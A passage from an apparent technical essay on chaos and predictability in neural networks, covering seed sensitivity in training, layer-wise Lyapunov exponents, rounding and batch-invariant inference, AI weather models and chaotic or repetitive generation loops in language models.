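where tanh is an S-shaped curve through the origin. They trained it on eight random data points with ordinary gradient descent and no randomness. If the two neurons ever have identical weights, they receive identical corrections and stay identical from then on. The states with identical neurons form a plane in the four-dimensional space of weights, and a run that enters the plane never leaves. There is a second such plane where each neuron's weights are the negatives of the other's. With a large step size, 2.7, nearly every run is either drawn towards one of these planes or fails, with its weights growing without limit.

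On the first plane the weights wander over a chaotic attractor and never settle. The Lyapunov exponent is 0.119 per step for small differences within the plane. For small differences that point away from the plane, the largest exponent is −0.019, so on average nearby runs are pulled in. But this exponent was positive in 28.9% of 32-step stretches, meaning that nearby runs were pushed away from the plane. The chaotic motion keeps bringing runs close to the places where this happens, and some of them escape to the other plane or to infinity. Ly and Gong found the starting points of the escaping runs scattered throughout the basin at every magnification they tried.

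To measure what this does to a forecast, they took pairs of starts that differed by at most ε in each weight and counted how often the two ended differently. For small ε this fraction follows

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

where φ is the uncertainty exponent. If the border between two basins were a smooth surface, φ would be 1, and halving the error would halve the risk of a wrong forecast. Ly and Gong measured φ = 0.080. At that value, halving the risk requires measuring the start nearly 6,000 times more precisely, and a millionfold improvement still leaves a third of the risk.

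Ordinary chaos usually leaves long-run averages predictable, but a forecaster who can't tell which attractor a run will reach can't forecast even those. In Ly and Gong's small model, the risk of predicting the wrong attractor falls towards zero as precision improves, provided the exponent is above zero. Their claim that no increase in precision can solve the problem is therefore slightly too strong. But the risk falls so slowly that going from one decimal place to sixteen would reduce it only about 16-fold.

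The small model has a further weakness as an example of unpredictable behaviour. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), a neuron computes the same function when both its weights are negated. The two planes therefore contain the same functions, and a user could not tell which plane a run had reached. Only failed runs end in a visibly different way. The riddling also depends on the step size. Ly and Gong found none at 0.1 and only a partial form at 1.

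### How far the small model carries over

Ly and Gong then trained about 500,000 deep networks. Their main example has 12 layers and 12,036 weights, and they trained it to read handwritten digits after deliberately mislabelling half the training images. Some neurons in the last hidden layer shrank to nothing during training, and Ly and Gong classified each run by which neurons had vanished. On one grid of starting weights they counted 1,772 different outcomes. The uncertainty exponent was 0.000, give or take 0.002, over ten orders of magnitude. When two starts differed only in the last bit, the runs still ended differently 47.7% of the time. The result was the same on ordinary processors, which repeat a calculation exactly, and on graphics chips, which don't.

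Networks that lose different neurons may still behave the same way, so Ly and Gong also compared the networks' answers. Pairs of networks gave different answers on about 2.9% of the images, no matter how close together they had started. Ly and Gong saw similar signs with other types of network, including BERT, with other training methods, and without the wrong labels.

This is good evidence that more precise starting weights don't help, but weaker evidence that the basins are riddled. Ly and Gong could check the mathematical conditions for riddling in the small model. They could not do this for deep networks, where they call riddling a candidate explanation. A flat line over ten orders of magnitude also has a simpler possible cause. The early steps of training may enlarge every error to its full size, just as a forecast of the fiftieth bounce on the pinball table is equally bad whether the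 first measurement was off by a millimetre or a nanometre. The outcome would then look equally uncertain at every scale a computer can represent, whether or not the basins are riddled at finer scales. Under either explanation, knowing the starting weights more precisely would do little to improve a forecast.

### What stays the same from run to run

Accuracy remained predictable in all of these experiments. Every setting that Kwok and colleagues tried on the photographs gave an average accuracy between 88% and 90%, including for the runs they had nudged. On the grid that produced 1,772 outcomes, the networks that learned at all averaged 97.6% accuracy, with a spread of half a percentage point.

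Summers and Dinneen repeated the one-bit experiment on several networks and image collections. They found that the average can stay steady while individual answers change.

| Task and network | Spread in accuracy after one-bit changes (standard deviation, points) | Test images on which a pair disagrees, one-bit changes | The same, all sources of randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small network | 0.035 | 0.30% | 0.56% |
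| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 0.41 | 19.8% | 20.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 14 layers | 0.21 | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 0.13 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs), 18 layers | 0.09 | 20.6% | 20.7% |

The ImageNet networks classified about 72% of images correctly. A forecaster who had trained one network could predict the next one's accuracy to within a few tenths of a percentage point, but would mispredict about one in five of its individual answers.

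Even those answers are far from random. The 14-layer networks each misclassified about 10% of the images. If no two networks shared a mistake, a pair would disagree on about 20% of the images. Pairs actually disagreed on 10.6%, so both networks must have misclassified at least 4.7% of the images, nearly half of each one's mistakes. Some images are hard for every run, while the seed decides the answer on others that are close calls.

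The seed therefore affects which borderline cases a network gets wrong, how it represents images internally, and which of its neurons stay in use, but hardly affects its average score. Models can also learn different rules, as in a set of 270 discussed later. None of these experiments involved retraining a large language model from scratch, so we can't tell from them whether a second run of gemma's tuning would also have produced a model that nearly always answers 17. That preference might be as stable across runs as an accuracy score, or it might vary with the seed, as the answers to borderline cases do.

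Averaging the answers of several networks makes the outcome more predictable. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, pairs of single networks disagreed on 10.7% of the images, pairs of five-network averages on 4.1%, and pairs of twenty-network averages on 2.0%. Training twenty networks takes twenty times as much computation as training one. Averaging the answers from snapshots of a single run, over several slightly altered copies of each test image, reduced variation by up to 61% with no extra training.

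### Making training smooth enough to forecast

Developers often want to know what a model would have been like if they had left out some of the training data. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, point out that the error of such a forecast has two parts:

average squared error = (forecast − average outcome)² + spread of outcomes around their average

Better methods can reduce the first part. The second comes from the randomness of training, and no forecast based on the data alone can remove it. Ilyas and Engstrom eliminate it by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data. They then ask how that run would have turned out without certain examples.

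Their method calculates a slope for every training example, which gives the change in the finished model's loss on a test question if that example had counted slightly more. Such a slope, taken through the whole of training, is a metagradient. The forecast is then simple:

loss without some examples ≈ loss with all of them − sum of the slopes of the missing ones

Straight-line forecasts like this one are useless if small changes to the data make the result jump erratically, as they often do in standard training. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, found that the slopes were often infinite. They devised a test that takes three training runs: one on the original data, one with a small change to the data, and one with twice that change. If doubling the change moves most of the weights further in the same direction, the training is metasmooth.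 Ordinary training setups failed the test. Making the network wider, scaling down its final output and moving normalisation (a standard rescaling step) ahead of the activation function all made training smoother. The smoothest setups were still almost as accurate as the best ones.

The forecasts were very good when training was smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, about 500 photographs, retrained the network, and compared the actual losses on test images with the forecasts. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.96 over many such removals, against about 0.25 for earlier methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and earlier methods did no better than guessing. The forecasts became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, because the straight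 line is a poorer approximation over larger changes.

The effect of leaving out 500 photographs was predictable here, even though that is a far larger change than flipping one bit. Extreme sensitivity therefore seems to come from particular ways of training, not from neural networks in general. Timing appears to matter too. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often skip the search for a smoother setup by training normally for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that sensitivity is greatest at the start of training. But the method can't account for the influence of the data used in those first steps.

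It is less clear how much making training predictable hurts performance. Ly and Gong also found that training becomes reproducible when the step size is small enough, but performance got worse in most of their setups. Engstrom and colleagues changed the network's design as well as its training settings and lost little accuracy. They worked mainly with one small image network, so their result may not hold for the largest models.

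Calculating the slopes for a single test question takes three to five times as much computing as the training itself. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to many questions at once. Both versions need a completed training run to start from. A developer can use them to estimate how a model would have differed without a certain batch of documents, but not to predict what an untried training recipe will produce.

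## Does one pass through a trained network amplify small differences?

Small differences could also grow inside a finished model, as a prompt passes through its layers. To study this, researchers treat depth as time. The state of the system consists of the lists of numbers that stand for the tokens, each layer is one step, and the rule is

state after a layer = state before it + the layer's correction

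Two runs can end up in slightly different states because their prompts differ slightly or because two chips round the same calculation differently. If the layers amplify that difference, a predictor who knows the prompt or the hardware only approximately will get the scores wrong.

### Order and chaos in random networks

The theory began with untrained networks. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied very wide networks with random weights. In each layer, a neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and a random offset, and puts the sum h through an S-shaped function φ such as tanh. When two inputs are almost the same, one layer multiplies the squared distance between them, on average, by

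χ = σ² × average of φ′(h)²

Here σ² is the variance of the weights times the number of inputs to each neuron, and φ′ is the slope of the S-shaped function. Large weights increase the difference between the two inputs, and the flat ends of the function reduce it.

When χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and any two inputs become more alike with every layer, until even pictures of a cat and a lorry produce nearly the same values in the last layers. When χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, and nearly identical inputs move apart. The S-shaped function keeps every value between −1 and 1, so differences grow within fixed limits, as they do in the logistic map. The Lyapunov exponent per layer is half of ln χ, because χ refers to squared distances.

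A very deep network is hard to train in either phase. Backpropagation calculates the slope of the loss for every weight, working backwards from the last layer to the first. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) showed that each layer on the way back multiplies the squared size of the slopes by the same χ. Over a hundred layers, a χ of 0.9 shrinks the squared size about 38,000-fold, so the first layers receive almost no correction, while a χ of 1.1 enlarges it about 14,000-fold.

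Schoenholz and colleagues then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits and small photographs. Training worked only at depths up to about six times the correlation depth, the number of layers over which the gap between the similarity of two inputs and its final value shrinks by a factor of e. In the ordered phase this depth is −1/ln χ, so a network with χ = 0.9 can be trained with up to about 57 layers, and one with χ = 0.99 with up to about 600. Very deep networks have to start close to χ = 1, the border called the edge of chaos. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) reports that trained networks also perform best on test data if they started near this border.

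Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, makes a broader claim in a blog post: today's neural networks must largely lack sensitive dependence on initial conditions, because backpropagation would not work otherwise. This is plausible, because backpropagation computes slopes. A slope describes the effect of a very small change, and if the output jumps about erratically, the slope does not predict the effect of a step of practical size. But the claim is too strong as a strict rule, since the networks of Schoenholz and colleagues could also learn on the chaotic side of the border if they were shallow enough. Cohen allows one exception that matters a good deal for forecasting, the moment when a language model picks one word from several candidates.

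Strictly speaking, a single pass cannot be chaotic, because a Lyapunov exponent is defined over infinitely many steps and a transformer has finitely many layers. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses only finite-time exponents, which give the average growth rate over the network's layers. If each of twelve layers doubles a difference, it grows 4,096-fold and then stops growing. For a forecaster, that total factor matters more than whether the growth is called chaos.

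The factor also depends on the input and on the direction of the difference. Storm and colleagues, in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (2023), found that in narrow trained classifiers the large exponents form ridges in input space, along the borders between classes. A small change can move an input on a ridge into another class, while the same change elsewhere has very little effect.

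### What training does to the layers

Farid measured how these exponents change during training, using saved copies of two small language models, Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-160M (12 layers). For each layer, Farid found the direction in which a tiny difference grows most, and subtracted the growth of the state itself. Before training, this exponent averaged 0.75 in the smaller model and 0.59 in the larger, so a typical layer roughly doubled a difference in its most sensitive direction. By the end of training, the averages were 2.32 and 2.17, so a typical layer multiplied such a difference by nine or ten.

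The whole stack amplified differences far less than the millionfold that would result if six layers each multiplied the same difference by ten. Its exponent, this time including the growth of the state, rose only from 0.87 to about 1.1 per layer in the smaller model and from 0.45 to 0.58 in the larger, which gives total stretches of roughly 750 and 1,000 times. The state also grows, by a factor of around a hundred in the smaller model if one works backwards from Farid's averages, so even the worst-placed error grows only about tenfold relative to the state from the first layer to the last.

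The stretching doesn't accumulate across layers because the direction one layer stretches most is seldom the one the next layer stretches most. Farid found that this mismatch increased during training. The measurements cover only eight 16-token prompts, on models far smaller than those in commercial use.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, made related measurements on larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. The leading directions of neighbouring layers matched hardly better than chance, although this was already true of OLMo before training. A token's list of 4,096 numbers in Llama can change in as many independent directions, but effectively only about seven carry a difference from the first layer to the last. In OLMo the figure was about 326 with random weights and 42 after training. Training thus leaves a model sensitive to a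 few kinds of change and rather insensitive to the others, which make up most of a random disturbance.

*Chaos in reason* (2026) describes supporting work by Tomihari and colleagues. They found that the normalisation steps inside a transformer, which repeatedly rescale its numbers to a standard size, keep the largest exponents close to zero.

### How rounding enters

Farid used slopes, and so did Fernando and Guitchounts. Using slopes means treating the network as a smooth function. The program that runs on a chip is not quite smooth, because the computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose the computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two fours first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines added the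 same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, examined what rounding does inside Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They nudged the numbers that represent the prompt and measured how far the output of the last layer moved. What happened depended mainly on the size of the nudge:

- In the constant regime, the nudge is so small that it disappears in the rounding, and the output stays the same to the last bit. For one prompt in Llama, with 32-bit numbers, this held for nudges up to about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ on average.
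- In the chaotic regime, the nudge survives the first layers and sets off a cascade of different roundings. These rounding errors then determine how the output changes, and the direction of the nudge hardly matters.
- In the signal-dominated regime, the nudge is large enough to outweigh the rounding (0.1, for example), and the output responds much as the slopes predict.

In Llama, the size of the smallest nudge that changed the output varied only about threefold across all 4,096 directions. The slopes alone would suggest a much wider range, because the model magnifies a difference 615-fold in its most sensitive direction and shrinks it almost to nothing in its least sensitive one.

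Islam and colleagues also increased the nudge in tiny steps and divided the change in output at each step by the size of the step. The median ratio was exactly zero for both models, on both general-knowledge questions and harmful requests, while the mean was between about 260,000 and 8.8 million. They differ so much because the output stays flat for long stretches, with rare jumps, and even a small jump divided by a tiny step gives an enormous ratio. For example, a jump of 0.0001 over a step of 10⁻¹² would give a ratio of 100 million.

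The means are therefore less alarming than they sound. The largest overall change in the output that Islam and colleagues list is about 0.015. In three of the four combinations of model and question set, the gap between the top two tokens' scores stayed the same to four decimal places, so the nudges almost certainly did not change which token came first.

"Chaotic" is also a debatable name for the middle regime. In Llama's most sensitive direction, a single measurement with a small nudge gave a stretch of more than 900, although the true value is 615. Islam and colleagues repeated the measurement with a little random noise and averaged the results. The estimate fell to about 600 after ten repetitions and was steady after a hundred. The underlying function is therefore smooth, with a moderate slope, and rounding errors obscure it. Using more digits moved the middle regime to smaller nudges.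 On the pinball table, by contrast, the amplification comes from the shape of the discs and would be just as strong in exact arithmetic.

### Near ties

Rounding matters most at Cohen's exception. Scores change gradually, but the model picks only one token, so when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding error in the last digit can change which one it picks.

Islam and colleagues took the prompt "The capital of France is", for which one token should normally have a clear lead, and altered the numbers representing it until the top two tokens were almost level. They then varied these numbers over a grid of points 10⁻¹⁰ apart. Neighbouring points produced different winners about 16% of the time, and the areas in which each token won were split into about 800 separate patches. Near a tie, the winner can't be reliably predicted without reproducing the arithmetic exactly.

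The experimenters built the tie, so the 16% doesn't measure how often ties occur in ordinary use. Other evidence suggests that they are uncommon at any one token. Rounding changed few of the answers in Ansari's comparison of two machines. Thinking Machines generated a thousand texts about Richard Feynman at temperature zero, and rounding changed none of the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of the texts continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". A long answer has many tokens, so it has many chances of a tie. How far two texts diverge after they first differ is a question about generation rather than a single pass.

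Islam and colleagues go further and blame rounding for many failures of systems in which several models work together, citing failure rates of 23% and 31%. But they did not test any such system, and misinterpreted messages between models could cause just as many failures without any rounding.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

The Feynman texts differed because the order of the additions varied between runs. A graphics chip's many cores (small processors working side by side) may finish in an unpredictable order, but a normal forward pass contains no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. A chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times gives the same bits every time. Thinking Machines showed that the cores' finishing order, which many engineers blamed for such variation, is not the main cause.

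The results change with the number of other people using the server. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and its software divides the work according to the batch's size. In a large batch, each core can calculate whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds up the parts, which changes the order of the additions. The same set of requests would always produce the same answers, but the variation looks random to users because they can't see who else is using the server.

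Thinking Machines rewrote the three operations that involve long sums so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. One of these is attention, which updates a token's list using the lists of earlier tokens. Ordinary software might divide a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 one time and a different number of parts the next. The new version always divides it into three parts of 256 and a last part of 232. These changes made the Feynman texts identical.

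Making answers repeatable slows the server down. In Thinking Machines' test, the time to produce a thousand short answers rose from 26 seconds to 42. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, have since reduced the overhead to about 34%. But the slower arithmetic applies to the whole batch, even if only one request needs it. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request out of eleven needed a repeatable answer, the server's total output fell by 56%. It proposes generating text at full speed, checking it with repeatable arithmetic, and redoing any part that does not match. The overhead then depends mostly on how many requests need repeatable answers.

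Operators have to control more than batch size. Servers often store their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them, and *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines how this reuse can change the answer. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, Karvonen and colleagues point out that the choice of parts can depend on the other requests in the batch. A different choice disturbs the calculation much more than a rounding error does. Fixing the order of additions guarantees identical results only on the same type of chip with the same software. New code can easily make results depend on the batch again, so *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) makes independence from the batch a condition for accepting graphics-chip code written by AI models.

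Even so, engineers can remove this part of a model's unpredictability by making its arithmetic repeatable, if they accept the drawbacks. No one can do the same for the weather. Near ties would remain, and although repeatable arithmetic settles each one the same way every time, a slightly different prompt can still tip it the other way.

### AI weather models and the butterfly effect

In a 2023 pilot experiment by Tobias Selz and George Craig, the Pangu weather model did not reproduce the atmosphere's sensitivity to tiny errors. Selz and Craig have since tested Pangu and five newer models in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). These models produce a forecast in many passes. Each pass typically moves the weather forward by six hours, and its output becomes the input of the next.

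For each model, they started five forecasts from states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty about today's weather. In the most detailed version of ICON, a physics-based model, the differences in wind energy grew about 100,000-fold within 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. None of the AI models behaved like this. The table shows how fast the differences grew at first and how far ahead, according to each model, anyone could forecast with near-perfect measurements.

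| Model | Growth of tiny differences at first | Implied limit on forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| ICON (physics-based) | very fast, in rainy areas | 12 to 13 days |
| Pangu, Aurora | slow | none |
| FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, ordinary processor | slow | none |
| FourCastNet and GenCast, graphics chip | slightly faster, from numerical noise | unclear |
| NeuralGCM, graphics chip | fast, from numerical noise | about 17 days |
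| GraphCast, ordinary processor | fast, from numerical noise | about 17 days |
| GraphCast, graphics chip | fast, from numerical noise | about 15 days |

Where the AI models did show fast growth, rounding was the likely cause. The models calculate with fewer digits on graphics chips, and the resulting errors can be larger than the differences Selz and Craig introduced. The noise spread evenly over the map, with no connection to rain, and in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM it vanished on an ordinary processor. Islam and colleagues found that rounding controlled a language model's output under similar conditions.

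Selz and Craig attribute the missing butterfly effect to the training data, since neither the size nor the design of a model made much difference. The models learned from reconstructions of past weather whose errors are about a thousand times larger than the differences in the experiment. Most of the models also trained on a loss that is lowest when the forecast is the average of all the weather that could follow from such an uncertain starting point. Two almost identical starting points have almost identical averages, so even a perfectly trained model of this kind should give almost the same forecast for both.

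The AI models do reproduce the slower growth of larger errors. From about the second day, differences doubled roughly once a day in all of them and in ICON. Everyday forecasts start with these larger errors, so the missing butterfly effect does not seem to make those forecasts worse. But it makes the models misleading about the atmosphere. A scientist who relied on Pangu would conclude that better measurements could extend weather forecasts indefinitely.

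## Do small differences grow as a model writes?

In a single forward pass, an error can grow through at most about a hundred layers. A long answer takes thousands of passes, and each one starts from the text earlier passes produced.

The software never goes back to change a token, so once two runs differ in one token, every later pass works from different text. An answer that opens with "No" instead of "Yes" will usually go on to give reasons for the opposite conclusion, but swapping "big" for "large" may change nothing that matters. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, altered one token in text that three small Pythia models were writing, and the difference persisted in all 32 trials with each model. This is almost true by definition, because the altered token stays in the text, and it doesn't show how far the later text strays.

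If each token independently has a probability q of differing between two texts of n tokens, the texts match completely with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is one in a thousand, answers of 100 tokens match 90% of the time, answers of 1,000 tokens 37% of the time, and answers of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 times. No error has to grow for this to happen, so it is not a sign of chaos when long answers rarely match word for word.

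### Three reasons why texts diverge

Most differences between two answers to the same prompt come from deliberate sampling with different seeds.

Rounding errors can also tip a near tie, as they did in the Feynman texts. A tiny difference then becomes visible, but the last part of that growth happens in a single step, when the software picks the winner.

The input can also change. A user may word a follow-up question differently, or a search engine may return different results from the day before. Fixing the seed and making the arithmetic repeatable don't prevent these changes.

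The causes can combine. A rounding error may change one word in a search query, so that the search returns a different page and the model works from different facts in each run.

### A tiny nudge to a reasoning model

In *Chaos in reason*, physicists in Budapest looked for chaos in ordinary generation. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and ran it at temperature zero. They made each pair of runs by adding a tiny random vector to the prompt's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens). They tracked how far apart the two runs were in their text and in the network's internal state.

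In about 90% of the pairs, both runs wrote identical text at first, and the distance between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then the nudge changed one token, the distance jumped, and it soon levelled off. An exponential curve generally fitted these jumps poorly. The physicists concede that they could not get a robust overall estimate of the Lyapunov exponent, and they propose counting the tokens until the first difference instead.

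They also limited how many earlier tokens the model could take into account. With a very short window the texts diverged almost at once, and with a long one they diverged later. With windows of intermediate length they never diverged, because new tokens, identical in both texts, pushed the altered prompt out of the window before it had changed any choice of token. Any trace of the alteration left in the newer tokens was evidently too weak to change a later choice, whereas an error that compounded from token to token should have survived.

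The experiments therefore show sensitivity, but not chaos in the strict sense, which requires sustained exponential growth. The physicists also found recurring patterns and fractal-like structure in the last layer, similar to those of known chaotic systems, but they treat the fractal dimension only as a rough indicator. The nudges were about as small as the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the model's 16-bit arithmetic, so rounding may have caused part of the divergence.

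Forecasting depends on whether a nudge grows while the texts still agree. If it does not grow, it can change which token is chosen only where the top two scores are closer together than the effect of the nudge, and such places become rarer in proportion as the nudge shrinks. A nudge ten times smaller would then let the texts agree for about ten times as long. Under chaos, the same reduction would add only a fixed number of tokens before the texts differ, as on the pinball table. Measuring how the time to the first difference depends on the size of the nudge would directly distinguish the two cases.

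### Chaos in a smoothed version of the loop

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, avoided the jumps by doing away with the choice of a token. Some recent methods, such as one called Soft Thinking, feed the model an average of all the tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. If the next token is "cat" with probability 0.6 and "dog" with probability 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "cat" plus 0.4 times that of "dog". Jones gave the model a fixed chat prompt followed by one such soft token x, and replaced x at each step with

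F(x) = Σₜ pₜ(x) eₜ

where eₜ is the embedding of token t and pₜ its probability. The text that the loop "writes" is the most likely token at each step. For most of the models, F is smooth, so a small change in x gives a small change in the next x, and the usual tools for studying chaos apply. The derivative of F, which determines how much one step stretches a small difference, has three factors:

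DF(x) = (1/T) × C × J

J is the derivative of the network, and gives the change in its final internal state for a small change in its input. C is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's probabilities. It is large when the probability is divided among tokens with very different embeddings, and close to zero when one token has nearly all of it. (This form is for models that use the same embeddings for input and output. In others, C is the covariance between the two sets.)

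The formula explains why Jones found chaos at intermediate temperatures. When T is high enough, 1/T is so small that every difference shrinks and the loop settles on a single state. When T is very low, one token usually has almost all the probability, and C shrinks faster than 1/T grows. In between, several tokens have substantial probability, and differences can grow.

Jones tested 15 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Llama-3 families. Changing the temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of the 14 models that were not mixtures of experts. Jones also steered models by adding a fixed vector to the network's internal state. For Llama-3.3-70B, about a fifth of the tested combinations of temperature and steering strength were chaotic, and at others the loop settled into a repeating text. At one setting, the smallest Qwen model wrote either "The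 existence" in paragraph after paragraph or "is it is it" without end, depending on where the loop started, so a forecaster would have needed to know which starting points led to which text.

Some of the chaos was temporary. Jones classified most settings from 300 steps. In a sample of 192 chaotic settings from one scan, 49 had settled into a repeating pattern after 100,000 steps and 143 had not. Jones proved with computer assistance that three of the repeating patterns exist, but there is no such proof for the chaos.

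### Forecasting the smoothed loop

When a small change of steering or temperature makes a repeating pattern disappear, the loop still slows down near the place where the pattern used to be. Close to that place, one lap of the former pattern changes the state by a simple rule:

new u = u + aε + bu²

Here u is the position along the slow direction and ε is how far the setting is past the point where the pattern disappeared. Jones calculated a and b from the network's derivatives, without fitting them to observed passages, and used the rule to predict how many laps the loop would take to get through.

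Jones tested 48 such passages in the smallest Qwen model, in two rounds, and fixed the forecasts before running the tests. A version of the forecast that treats the motion as continuous was within one lap of the result in 42 of them. For one of the longest, it predicted 154.7 laps and the loop took 155. The six misses all came from the same vanished pattern, where the passages were 3% to 5% shorter than predicted. In the first round, the continuous version was the secondary forecast. The primary one, which applied the rule lap by lap, missed one passage in 24 by two laps. Both rounds therefore failed the strict criterion that every primary forecast be within one lap. The forecasts are still impressive, because they were made from a network's weights and cover behaviour that lasts for hundreds of steps. However, they predict a duration under controlled conditions, not what a model will write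 for a user.

Another test used rounding errors as the small difference. Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice from the same starting state, changing only how the computer grouped them into batches, which alters the rounding. The text changed in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the periodic ones. In the chaotic loops, the two runs separated at about the rate the Lyapunov exponent predicts. When Jones kept the batch shape fixed, repeat runs were identical to the last bit.

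This pattern matches that of the pinball table and is good evidence of chaos in a trained language model. For models with seven or eight billion parameters, the largest exponents that Jones measured without steering were 0.30 to 0.88 per step. By the horizon formula, an error of one millionth reaches full size in about 46 steps at the lower value and 16 at the higher. But the contrast between the two kinds of loop depended on 64-bit arithmetic. With bfloat16, a coarse 16-bit format, even the periodic loops' internal states separated within a step or two in almost every case.

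A chaotic state doesn't always produce unpredictable text. In 65 of the 182 chaotic cases Jones found along one line of settings, the most likely tokens repeated exactly for all 2,000 steps, although the underlying probabilities never did. Someone who had seen a few repetitions could have forecast the text perfectly without being able to forecast the state.

### What carries over to ordinary text

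Ordinary generation is a different system, because its context grows with every token and the software feeds back one chosen token instead of an average. Jones does not claim that ordinary sampled text is chaotic, and the tests on real questions are a reason to be cautious about assuming it is. Changing the batch altered 21% of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to 256 school mathematics problems when it used Soft Thinking, but only 2.3% when it used ordinary temperature-zero generation.

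In three reasoning models with ordinary sampling, changing the batch changed between 10% and 22% of the answers. All of these changes occurred on problems where at least one of the two runs hit its length limit, and none of the 477 answers changed when both runs finished within it. Rounding could therefore change the wording of a chain of thought without changing the answer, and forecasters often care only about the answer.

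Jones also found that Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on multiplication problems whose prompts made its soft-token loop chaotic, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for the problems' difficulty.

Vera Zúñiga gives a further reason not to transfer exponents from an artificial loop to ordinary text. In that study, a model repeatedly redrew the tokens in a ring, using only a few neighbours on either side. Two copies of the ring differed in one token and used the same random draws, so any further difference had to come from that token. Vera Zúñiga found a sharp transition at a temperature of about 0.44, and for four months mistook effects of the set-up for properties of the models. Putting a single start marker in front of the model's input largely removed the frozen state behind the transition. The Lyapunov exponent, too, depended mostly on the set-up. Across ten models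 it varied by only 0.051, while changing the number of neighbours and the temperature moved it between 0.122 and 0.804. (It did change as one model was trained, from slightly negative to clearly positive.)

Jones's exponents also depend on how the loop is built. When Qwen2.5-7B received its last 8 or 16 soft tokens instead of only the last one, the share of tested temperatures that gave chaos rose from a third to more than four fifths. Farid wrote in November 2026 that nobody had yet measured the exponent for ordinary generation. It is unclear even how to define the exponent for discrete tokens, because two different texts cannot differ by less than one token.

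### Repetition loops

Feedback can also make a text easier to predict. Farid gave 40 prompts to each of two small, older models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, and generated 320 tokens from each prompt at temperature zero. For each model, 37 of the 40 texts ended in a loop, repeating a passage typically a little over 20 tokens long. The full context keeps growing, so the model never returns to exactly the same state, but the recent text recurs as it would on a periodic attractor.

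Above temperature zero, the sampler can break out by picking a different token. Suppose that at some point in the loop the repeated token's score is higher than its closest rival's by a gap Δ, and ignore all other tokens. The probability of escaping there is

exp(−Δ/T) / (1 + exp(−Δ/T))

which at low temperatures is nearly exp(−Δ/T). Chemists use the same expression for the rate at which molecules cross an energy barrier, so Farid describes a repetition loop as a trap whose depth is the gap.

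The loop gets harder to escape as it continues, because each repetition adds another example of the same passage to the context. Farid measured the smallest gap in each round of the loop. The table shows the median of these gaps for GPT-2 and the chance of escape that the formula gives at that point.

| Round of the loop | Smallest gap in scores | Chance of escape at temperature 0.5 | Chance of escape at temperature 1 |
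|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.36 | 33% | 41% |
| 6th | 2.33 | 0.9% | 9% |
| 20th | 3.63 | 0.07% | 3% |

In most loops the gap eventually levelled off, at a median of about 4.2 in GPT-2. The model can then escape in any round, and is certain to if the text continues forever, but escaping can take many more rounds than any real answer would contain. For a 50% chance of escape, the model needed a temperature of 0.67 if it had one round, and 0.40 if it had 1,024.

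A predictor can use this without knowing the seed. The scores from one run at temperature zero are enough to calculate the chance that a loop will last any given number of rounds at any other temperature. Farid checked these probabilities against 128 samples for each of several loops, and the largest error was about seven percentage points, which is within sampling error. This method forecasts a rate from the model's internal numbers, and it works because the text in a loop is already known.

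A model can escape a loop and still write bad text. Farid raised the temperature whenever GPT-2 began to loop, which cut the share of texts that ended in a loop from 68% to 6%. But 94% of the texts were still repetitive, because the repeated passages stayed in the context. Too high a temperature produces incoherent text instead. GPT-2 did best at a temperature of 0.8, where 82% of its texts were neither repetitive nor incoherent.

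Larger models in the Pythia family, up to one billion parameters, had deeper traps. Farid also tested a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 18 mathematics problems. At a temperature of 0.2 it never repeated itself exactly, but on 13 of the problems it kept rephrasing the same step until it ran out of tokens. The formula does not cover this kind of trap.

### Variation in long tasks

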